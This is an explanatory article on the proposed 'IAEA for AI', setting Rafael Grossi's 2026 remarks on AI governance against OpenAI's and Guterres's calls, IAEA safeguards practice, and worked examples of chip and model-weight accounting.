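# Rafael Grossi on the proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

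## What did the 2023 calls ask for, and what does the IAEA do?

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would inspect, audit and restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed such a body in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of it three weeks later.

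Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has been the IAEA's Director General since December 2019. He has said little about the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". His clearest statement came in a July 2026 interview, when he said he was no great supporter of "AI governance", the rules and institutions meant to steer how people build and use AI. Whether his doubts apply to the proposal depends on what its backers asked for and what the IAEA does, which are less alike than the proposal's name suggests.

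### The calls of 2023

The proposal dates from 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post on the company's website. By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than human experts in most fields. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that people could not simply wait and react to such a technology, just as they could not with nuclear energy. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, an international authority to inspect those developers, and more research on making superintelligence safe, which they called an open question.

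On the second point, they wrote tentatively that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". The authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI). It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. The three men gave no figure for the threshold, but they thought tracking compute and energy use would do much to make the scheme workable.

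They suggested that, as a start, companies could voluntarily agree to adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then implement those requirements. They did not say how national rules would become an international authority.

They also drew the scope narrowly. Companies and open-source projects could keep developing models below the threshold without licences or audits, which the three called burdensome. They considered the risks of 2023's AI comparable to those of other internet technologies, so by their account the new authority would have had nothing to inspect when it opened. It would deal with existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also suggested an idea that has persisted since, that developers might coordinate by agreeing to cap how fast the most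 advanced AI improves each year, with the new organisation's power behind the agreement.

Altman repeated the IAEA suggestion in Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023, during a world tour, according to an Associated Press report that Euronews ran as *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). "We face serious risk. We face existential risk," he said, as quoted in TribLive's version, *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN’s nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). He said the challenge was to manage those risks and still enjoy the technology's "tremendous benefits".

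Guterres took up the idea at a press conference on 12 June. His prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), is mostly about hatred and disinformation on social media. In it he urged governments to take seriously the AI developers who had compared the danger to nuclear war, but he did not mention the IAEA. In other remarks, he told reporters that he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today" (MalaysiaNow, 2023). He called the model "very interesting" but said that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", which is the staff he heads.

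His reason for liking the model is available only in paraphrase. According to the Associated Press report in The Independent, he liked that the IAEA is knowledge-based and has some regulatory powers. That is thin support for a comparison that has since become so widespread, and it doesn't specify which of the IAEA's powers he had in mind.

Five weeks later, on 18 July 2023, the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first meeting on the threats that AI poses to peace and security, as reported in UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023). In his published remarks, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses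 research but does not carry out inspections. A body modelled on the IPCC would have none of the powers in OpenAI's list.

In these statements, Altman and Guterres wanted a new body modeled on Grossi's agency. Neither asked the agency itself to take on AI.

### How the IAEA works

Article II of the IAEA's Statute, reproduced in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), gives it two tasks. It must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, links the promotion of peaceful nuclear energy to controls on weapons. States that join keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Those without nuclear weapons promise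 not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that they comply.

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, use records, measurements, cameras, seals and inspections to show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA has no general right to enter a country's nuclear plants, so it needs an agreement with the state. The treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement, covering all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty and accept safeguards only on what they offer.

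Next the state declares its nuclear plants and material to the IAEA. It sends design information for each plant, including the layout and the form, quantity and flow of the material. The first details of a new plant are due as soon as the state decides to build it. The agency uses this information to work out where to measure and which equipment matters. The plant's operator keeps accounts of every batch of material that comes in or goes out, and the state sends regular reports to the IAEA.

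Inspectors compare those reports with the records at the plant, and the records with the material. They count items, weigh them, take samples for laboratory analysis and examine the seals and camera footage that cover the time between visits. Much of this is statistical. At a store of fresh fuel, for instance, inspectors might count every item but test only enough to have a 50 per cent chance of catching a gross defect. How often they visit depends partly on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel.

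A state can also account perfectly for everything it declared while hiding the rest. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to get better at checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. The agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities only if the state has accepted both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement.

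The Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, which is made up of representatives of member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can call on that state to correct the violation and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA has no power to impose sanctions itself, and its influence comes from governments' trust in its measurements.

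### A material balance with numbers

Those measurements come down to bookkeeping. Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It opens the year with 120 kg of plutonium in stock, receives 600 kg and ships 590 kg, so its books should close at 130 kg. At the end of the year the operator measures everything on the premises and finds 127 kg. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

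(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock = (120 + 600 − 590) − 127 = 3 kg

The IAEA measures such a gap against the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses in processing. The missing 3 kg is a little over a third of that.

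The gap also doesn't mean that anyone took the plutonium. Where a plant handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. A plant that works with powders or liquids will nearly always show some difference, because weighing and processing are never perfect. For plutonium fuel fabrication, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.5 per cent (one standard deviation) when an operator closes the balance. That is 3 kg on the 600 kg that came in, so an honest operator would see a gap of this size quite often. But if errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce an apparent loss of 8 kg in fewer than one balance in two hundred.

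The method works less well at larger plants. For reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1 per cent. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, this comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could repeatedly take a few hundred grams and the total could stay within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore supplements the year-end balance with seals, cameras, interim checks and detailed knowledge of the plant's design.

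Unlike the IAEA, the authority OpenAI proposed had no task of promoting the technology, so it would have nothing to offer a country in return for admitting inspectors. OpenAI also wanted it to restrict deployment, and IAEA safeguards inspectors have no comparable power. They account for nuclear material and report what they find, while national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, whereas OpenAI proposed to begin with promises from companies.

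### The calls of 2026

Altman's public requests in 2026 were milder than the authority proposed in 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards with the United States in the lead. Each government would decide whether to adopt the standards, which would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Two days later, Altman took the call for global standards to the UN Security Council, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

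In private, Altman apparently still preferred the older idea. In October he discussed three possible routes to safe superintelligence with his staff, as The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He leaned towards an IAEA-like body that would inspect models above a capability threshold, and he opposed letting one company dominate, according to the retelling in Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). That account is second-hand and relies on two unnamed people. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which partly revives the 2023 cap on growth. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than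 people AI can get* that they did not propose anyone to check compliance.

Guterres put more weight on verification, meaning independent evidence that a party has done what it promised. On 16 September he warned that voluntary pauses that nobody can verify will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this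 meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also mentioned nuclear energy in that speech, but alongside aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust because its makers have to answer for it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

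## What has Grossi said about using his agency as the template?

Grossi is not known to have said whether his agency would be a good model for governing AI. His known remarks on AI are mostly about running nuclear plants or powering data centres. The clearest exception is a July 2026 interview with a Russian state news agency, in which he doubted that anyone could govern AI, but in the published answers he mentions neither OpenAI's proposal nor the IAEA as a template.

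### 2023

Searches in English, Spanish and French found no reply from Grossi to OpenAI's May 2023 post or to Guterres's endorsement the following month. He may still have replied, since he takes questions from reporters after IAEA board meetings and gives interviews in more than one language, and a passing answer is easy to miss.

When Grossi wrote about AI that summer, he wrote about its use in nuclear plants. His foreword to the June 2023 issue of the agency's Bulletin, published in Spanish as the IAEA's *Prefacio* (2023), called the pace of digital innovation astonishing and said that AI had taken giant strides even in recent months. He expected these advances to improve digital controls and automation at nuclear plants, which could make the plants safer, more secure and more efficient, and cut labour costs. He added that designers of small modular reactors and microreactors, which are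 much smaller than today's power reactors, already planned to use AI to automate and control them. He had noticed the same rapid progress that worried OpenAI's leaders, but he wrote about its uses in his own industry. The foreword does not discuss superintelligence, but that doesn't indicate his position on it, since a nuclear magazine is an unlikely place for him to give one.

The IAEA took a similar position. In the *Artificial Intelligence* chapter of its 2023 annual report, it acknowledged that AI brings risks and ethical concerns, but said its interest was in using AI tools in its own work on nuclear safety, security and safeguards. Its AI activities that year included a publication on AI in medical physics and a contest, run with three UN agencies, for start-ups working on farming and water management. MIT's written account of Grossi's September 2023 lecture there doesn't mention the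 proposal either.

### Electricity for data centres

Grossi talks about AI far more often as a source of demand for nuclear power. In a Spanish-language interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that the big technology companies were choosing nuclear energy because it is versatile, flexible and always available. He also said he saw a lot of interest in the link between AI, data centres and nuclear energy. The interview, El Cronista's *El hombre que vigila la energía nuclear mundial analizó el plan argentino*, is mainly about Argentina's plan to develop a small modular reactor. Grossi said the IAEA had attended the plan's launch and that he had offered the agency's help.

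In December 2025 the IAEA held a symposium on the theme, called "Atoms for Algorithms". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, participants discussed how nuclear plants could meet the growing demand from data centres, and how AI could help build and run those plants. Data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency, which is separate from the IAEA, expects that share to double by 2030. Grossi told the opening ceremony that "two forces are reshaping humanity's horizon at an unprecedented pace", meaning AI and the move to clean, reliable energy.

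Grossi also praised Russia at the symposium, according to www1.ru's *IAEA Chief Highlights Russia's High Achievements in AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025). He said the country has a highly qualified research base in mathematics and computer science and develops its own AI technology. He also called it the world's largest exporter of nuclear technology and a leading developer of advanced reactors. The site is Russian and calls Russia "our country", so it had an interest in selecting those remarks.

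This helps explain the optimism about AI that Grossi expressed seven months later, though it has no bearing on who should inspect AI developers. Promoting nuclear energy is one of the two tasks in the IAEA's Statute, and a large new buyer of electricity makes that task easier.

### A candidate to lead the UN

By the time of the symposium, Grossi was also running to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General. Argentina had nominated him on 26 November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi*. In his manifesto, *Renewing the Promise* (2025), he argued that the UN was still relevant but needed to become effective again. According to Dialogue Earth, which interviewed him in Vienna, he offered his habit of turning up and talking to every side as his qualification for the post.

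AI came up during the campaign for UN Secretary-General. In late April 2026, a week after answering member states' questions at the General Assembly, Grossi gave a half-hour interview to The Delegates Lounge (2026), a podcast about the UN. The conversation began with a drone strike that had damaged the protective structure at Chornobyl and then turned to AI. At a candidates' event that the UN held with Bloomberg, the moderator listed the "blistering and disruptive advance" of AI among the problems awaiting the next Secretary-General. Grossi also took questions on the record at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, for its *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. The July interview may therefore not be the only time in 2026 that he discussed how to govern AI.

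### The interview of July 2026

RIA Novosti, a Russian state-owned news agency, published Grossi's answers in Russian as several short stories on 7 and 8 July. His remarks on governing AI are in *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi came out against global control over artificial intelligence", 2026). The story consists of two quoted passages with a sentence of paraphrase between them.

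In the opening quotation, Grossi said he was no great supporter of "what some call AI governance". His reason was that the "algorithmic universe" is so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is going on in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all of that "in one bag" and pretend to be governing it.

RIA Novosti then paraphrased him as saying that a practical approach based on some common criteria was needed. Without a quotation, it is hard to know what he meant. The criteria could be technical tests that every country applies to AI systems, or broad principles that impose few obligations.

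In the other quotation, Grossi said it was very important to work with companies. He said people need to work with those at the forefront of technology to have "certain minimum guarantees", just as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the state corporation that runs Russia's nuclear industry. He didn't explain what the companies would guarantee or who would check. He ended by saying that he was optimistic about AI on the whole.

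Grossi is less hostile to rules in these answers than the first sentence suggests. He wants common criteria and guarantees from the leading developers, which is at least part of what most people mean by AI governance, and OpenAI's proposal also started with the companies. The Rosatom comparison is the only place in the published answers where he applied his agency's experience to AI, and he offered that experience as something to copy.

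RIA Novosti did not print the interviewer's question, and nothing else in the story shows what it was, so it is unclear how far Grossi's doubts extend. If he was asked about a single set of rules for all AI everywhere, his answer leaves room for a body that inspects only the few most powerful systems, but if he was asked about such a body, he came close to rejecting it.

The story doesn't specify which language Grossi spoke, so an English version may be a translation of a translation. This matters most for the phrase "minimum guarantees". The Russian word, *garantii*, ordinarily means guarantees or assurances, but it is also the official Russian term for IAEA safeguards. If Grossi said "safeguards", he was asking for something closer to what his inspectors do. But the ordinary meaning seems likelier, because the sentence is about companies and it is states that sign safeguards agreements.

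His candidacy is another reason to read his answer with care. The three countries he named are permanent members of the Security Council, and any of them could veto him. He therefore has little to gain from backing an authority that would restrict those countries' AI companies. There is no evidence that this shaped his answer, but he was speaking as a candidate as well as the head of the IAEA.

RIA's other stories show that the interview covered the UN post. RIA Novosti's *Гросси заявил, что при избрании генсеком ООН будет вести диалог со всеми* (2026) reported his promise to keep up a dialogue with everyone if he was elected. Another story, published about three hours later, is a brief exchange in which Grossi was asked whether he would use AI in office. He replied, "Of course. But the final decision must remain with a human."

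The second of these, RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026), describes the office as "secretary-general of the IAEA". No such post exists, and the reporter probably meant Secretary-General of the UN. The headline presents Grossi's reply about his own working habits as a general call for humans to keep making the decisions as AI develops.

He seems to have taken the same view of the IAEA's own work. Citizen Portal quotes him denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and reports him saying that AI helps to filter and sort information, but inspectors draw the conclusions. The report appears to be a machine-written summary of one of his public appearances, so it is weak evidence for his exact words, though the point agrees with what he told RIA.

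### How the story changed as it spread

The headline on the governance story is stronger than the quotations beneath it. Grossi did not use the words "global control" in either quoted passage. He said he was no great supporter, which is milder than coming out against something, and his reason was that governing AI is nearly impossible, not that it is undesirable. The Russian word *kontrol* also covers checking and supervision, so a Russian reader could easily conclude that Grossi objected to international inspection of AI, although he said nothing about inspection. An AI-written summary at the top of the page repeated the headline's claim and left out his milder wording.

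Two hours later, the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, ran its own version, *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* ("Grossi doubts that global control over AI is possible", 2026). This headline is closer to his argument, although "global control" is still the journalists' phrase. The paper quoted his remarks on complexity but dropped the sentence about "what some call AI governance", the term he was objecting to.

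In Saudi Arabia, Al Watan's *رقابة عالمية على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("Global oversight of artificial intelligence") reported on 13 July that Grossi wanted common standards instead of an attempt to impose comprehensive central management. It also reported that he blamed the number of different developers for making a single framework so difficult. He may well believe both things, but neither is in the answers that RIA quoted. The mention of central management matters most here, because it makes his remarks sound like a reply to the idea of an international AI authority.

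Al Watan then contrasted Grossi with Guterres, who had called for a global system to regulate AI and had warned about the use of advanced technology in armed conflict. The contrast fairly reflects their moods, but the two men were not debating each other in anything RIA published, and the story on AI governance does not mention Guterres.

### The contest for Secretary-General

The Security Council had not chosen a successor to Guterres by 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the end of his term. To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The Council first tests support in secret straw polls, in which members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed".

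According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), seven members encouraged Grossi and eight discouraged him in the tenth poll, on 30 November. Three of those eight were permanent members. The ballots don't identify the three, so they don't show how Russia, China or the United States regards him. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade body, led with eleven votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes to five, with only one permanent member against her.

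Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, though he thought someone new could make a last-minute bid. Grossi had not withdrawn, but he was two votes short and faced three possible vetoes. Even if he won, member states would decide whether to create an "IAEA for AI".

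## Do his reasons count against an IAEA-style body for AI?

Grossi's doubt is a good reason not to attempt a single authority over all AI. It is a weaker objection to the body OpenAI proposed in 2023, which would inspect only the few most powerful systems. That body has a problem he didn't raise, which is that a thief can copy a trained model without removing anything. His own suggestion, minimum guarantees from the leading companies, leaves out the states whose consent gives IAEA inspectors their access.

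### Is AI too hard to grasp?

The doubt is clearer in English. In RIA Novosti's *IAEA Chief Grossi Opposes Global Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Namibia's press agency carried, Grossi calls himself "not a great believer in what some call the governance of AI". He then says that the algorithmic universe "is very", breaks off, and says it is almost impossible to grasp what happens in Russia, China and the United States. The unfinished sentence suggests that the passage is a transcript of spoken English. The word "complex" is in the Russian version but not in this passage, so a translator may have added it to finish his sentence.

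On this wording, the difficulty he describes is mainly in knowing what other countries are doing, and the IAEA exists to solve that kind of problem for nuclear material. His reason counts against an AI agency only if something about AI would keep inspectors from finding out what a state is doing even after it lets them in. Grossi didn't say in his published answers what that might be, but other people have.

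In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina, of the UN's disarmament research institute, and Patricia Lewis, a former research director at the British think tank Chatham House, concluded that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. They pointed out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so keeping those materials from a country keeps it from building a bomb. The materials also give off measurable signatures, which let inspectors expose secret work from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and developers increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. Afina and Lewis still called the IAEA's safeguards record extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

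A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made the same contrast, focusing on what spies and customs officers can detect. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border. But once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own data). Governments also have no monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how that advanced AI requires.

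Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has also made this case. In October 2026 he told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible". He blamed the secrecy around advanced projects and the large number of users, and added that the technology spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

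Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, objected on different grounds in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Bulletin, June 2023). He argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, apparently a summary of the same article, adds that private companies dominate AI and that researchers should identify specific dangers before anyone designs controls.

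Stewart's objection is about timing, and better evidence could remove it. Three years later, governments still lacked the agreement he described. In September 2026, Guterres raised the alarm about AI shortly after President Donald Trump played down the risk, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

Grossi's scepticism is common among people who work on nuclear policy. In a review of the 2023 debate, the think tank CIRSD listed Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus among the advocates of an IAEA for AI, and Stewart and four other nuclear experts among its opponents. The pattern continued in 2025, when Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* responded to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had held up the IAEA as a guiding example.

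### The case for counting chips

Most of these objections apply to AI in general, but OpenAI's proposed authority would deal only with projects above its threshold, which need large physical facilities. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but gave this little weight because finished systems spread so widely. It matters greatly for inspection, though, because an inspector could visit the building, read the electricity meter and count the chips.

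In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants an international institution with access to at least part of the supply chain for computing power, so that it knows where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would check that no chips were going missing and that nobody was smuggling out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They would also audit AI trained or run at the largest sites against safety and security standards.

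The chip count would work much like the IAEA's material balance. Take an invented data centre that opens the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000. Its books should close at 115,000, but inspectors find 114,400:

(100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000) − 114,400 = 600 chips

Chips can be counted individually, like finished fuel assemblies, so measurement error can't explain the gap and the operator has to account for all 600. This part of the job would be easier for an AI inspector than for an inspector at a plutonium plant.

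It is harder to decide how much 600 chips matter. The IAEA has its significant quantity, 8 kg of plutonium, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Suppose the agency wants to catch any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The missing chips would need

10²⁶ ÷ (600 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds

which is about 13 years, too slow to be much of a worry. But if researchers found a training method that needed only a tenth of the calculations, the same chips could finish in 16 months. The amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink every time someone publishes a clever paper. An AI agency would have to keep revising its figure, and chips that it had written off as harmless could start to matter.

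A chip count also shows only what a site could do. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector walking through the site could not see the difference. In principle, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun part of the work to see whether the results match. This would use computing power and sacrifice some commercial secrecy. It would expose a false account of a declared training run, but it would not detect a run that the developer never declared.

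Hidden sites are a familiar problem for the IAEA. For AI, the obvious remedy is to track chips from the factory, as Brundage's supply-chain plan would allow. That works best for chips that manufacturers have not yet sold. For those already in use, the agency would first need to find out how many there are and who has them, and owners with something to hide would have good reason not to report them all.

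### Why the books balance after a theft

Model weights defeat this kind of bookkeeping altogether. Suppose a data centre holds one set of weights and a thief copies it. The original stays where it was, so the year-end sum is

(1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

and the books close perfectly. Nor is the loot hard to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

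To prevent this, inspectors would have to check who can access the weights, what leaves the building and over which connections. The IAEA does some security work of this kind with its seals and cameras, which back up its measurements. An agency guarding weights would have no measurements to back up, so it would rely entirely on security checks.

An IAEA-style body for AI would also have less time to respond to a theft. A plutonium thief needs at least a week to make bomb components, but someone who steals a model's weights and already has suitable chips could run it the same day. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

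The threshold is a good answer to Grossi while a system is in training, because training needs a very large and conspicuous building. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, Afina and Lewis are largely right. An agency that counted chips could still make later systems harder to train, but it could not recall weights that were already out. It would therefore be most useful before release, which is when OpenAI wanted the authority it proposed to be able to restrict deployment.

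### Guarantees from companies

Grossi's suggestion of seeking guarantees from the leading companies makes sense, because the developers know more about their systems than any government does. But his example, Rosatom, is not much like an AI company, because its head, Alexei Likhachev, sometimes negotiates on behalf of the Russian state.

He did so three days after RIA Novosti published the interview. On 10 July 2026 Likhachev and Grossi led the delegations at talks in Kaliningrad on the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, according to Atom Media's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026). Likhachev's delegation included the head of Russia's nuclear regulator. An American AI company would be unlikely to have its own regulator in its delegation.

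Grossi and the head of Rosatom meet often. They discussed non-proliferation in March, Rosatom said, according to Reuters' *IAEA director discusses non-proliferation with head of Russia's Rosatom* (2026). Grossi has told President Vladimir Putin that many countries want to cooperate with Rosatom and that the IAEA's presence is essential to support such projects, according to Interfax's *IAEA head says important to continue discussing nuclear security, non-proliferation with Russia* (2025).

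None of this replaces safeguards, which rest on agreements with states. If a country without nuclear weapons buys a Rosatom reactor, inspectors enter under that country's agreement with the IAEA, whatever Rosatom has promised. Russia, China and the United States, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, choose what to place under safeguards. These are the three countries whose AI Grossi found almost impossible to grasp, and his inspectors have the weakest right of entry there. An AI body that copied the IAEA's arrangements exactly would have the same weak right of entry where it most needed access.

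A company's guarantee also needs someone to check it. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. If the company checks itself, outsiders have only its word. It could hire an auditor, but the auditor would see only what the contract allowed. Its own government could compel it to give access, but foreign governments would then have to trust that government, and rivals probably wouldn't. Inspectors from an international agency could satisfy the rivals, but they would need the government's consent to enter the country, so the agency would need an agreement with a state.

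In its 2023 post, OpenAI also started with voluntary promises, but saw them as a first step towards national rules and an international agency. Grossi described no later stage. His guarantees could lead to an agency or replace one, so it is unclear whether he disagrees with OpenAI.

The "common criteria" that RIA Novosti attributed to Grossi have a closer parallel in the IAEA's guides to nuclear safety. Besides running safeguards, the agency publishes more than a hundred of these guides, on subjects from reactor core design to the training of plant staff, and leaves national regulators to apply most of them. An AI body could write standards in the same way without inspecting anyone. On 24 November, Guterres made a similar call for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, Xinhua reported. He also wanted independent oversight, which Grossi's answer did not include.

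### The American objection

The US government also rejects what it calls AI governance, so its position is easy to confuse with Grossi's. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP (2026) reported that he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He had said much the same at a UN debate in September 2025, according to Axios (2025).

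In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, along with regulation for particular sectors and uses. He said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Trump administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation, while China wants international bodies to have a larger role.

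If engineers found a cheap, reliable way to verify what every large data centre is doing, that would answer most of Grossi's doubt, since he complained that nobody could grasp what was going on. Kratsios would have no reason to change his mind, because he objects to international control whether or not it works. The two men may also disagree about the remedy, since Grossi wants countries to share some criteria, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's view that rules must be local.

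The American objection is the greater of the two obstacles to an IAEA for AI. An agency can improve its methods, as the IAEA did after 1993, but it can't inspect American developers if the United States refuses to let it in.

### A rival who wants nuclear-style rules

Ivonne A-Baki, another candidate for UN Secretary-General, took nearly the opposite position to Grossi. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. The Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), quotes her at more length as saying that the world was close to a third world war, in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons, and that humanity's most important tasks were to give up those weapons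 and to regulate AI.

A-Baki's comparison differs from OpenAI's because the IAEA mainly watches over civilian material, whereas she was talking about nuclear weapons, which she wants the world to abolish. In the remarks that Lrytas quotes, she doesn't mention the IAEA, inspectors or a new agency, so she leaves Grossi's practical question unanswered. She proposed that the United States and China reach an agreement on AI's future. She said Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were in a sense becoming friends and should cooperate instead of competing.

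She described herself as a very good friend of Trump, whom she got to know during her several terms as Ecuador's ambassador in Washington. That friendship might lead him to listen to her, but he was playing down the dangers of AI that same week, and his administration had already rejected global governance twice.

### A panel that assesses and does not inspect

Meanwhile, the UN has set up a different kind of body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits, much as the IPCC does for climate change, but have no power to inspect companies or data centres. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and that a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gives each of them a voice.

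Afina and Lewis had recommended something close to this in 2023. They wanted an international agency modelled on the IPCC, which would supply governments with data and build on Guterres's plan for a high-level advisory body. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, helped bring about both the panel and the Dialogue. Their policy centre had itself proposed an international panel, so they are not neutral about its value. For the release of new products, Afina and Lewis preferred the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and staged launches.

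The panel published a preliminary report at the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report called for urgent guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. On the second day of the meeting, RIA Novosti published Grossi's remarks. He may have had the meeting in mind when he spoke of "what some call the governance of AI", though nothing in his published answers confirms this.

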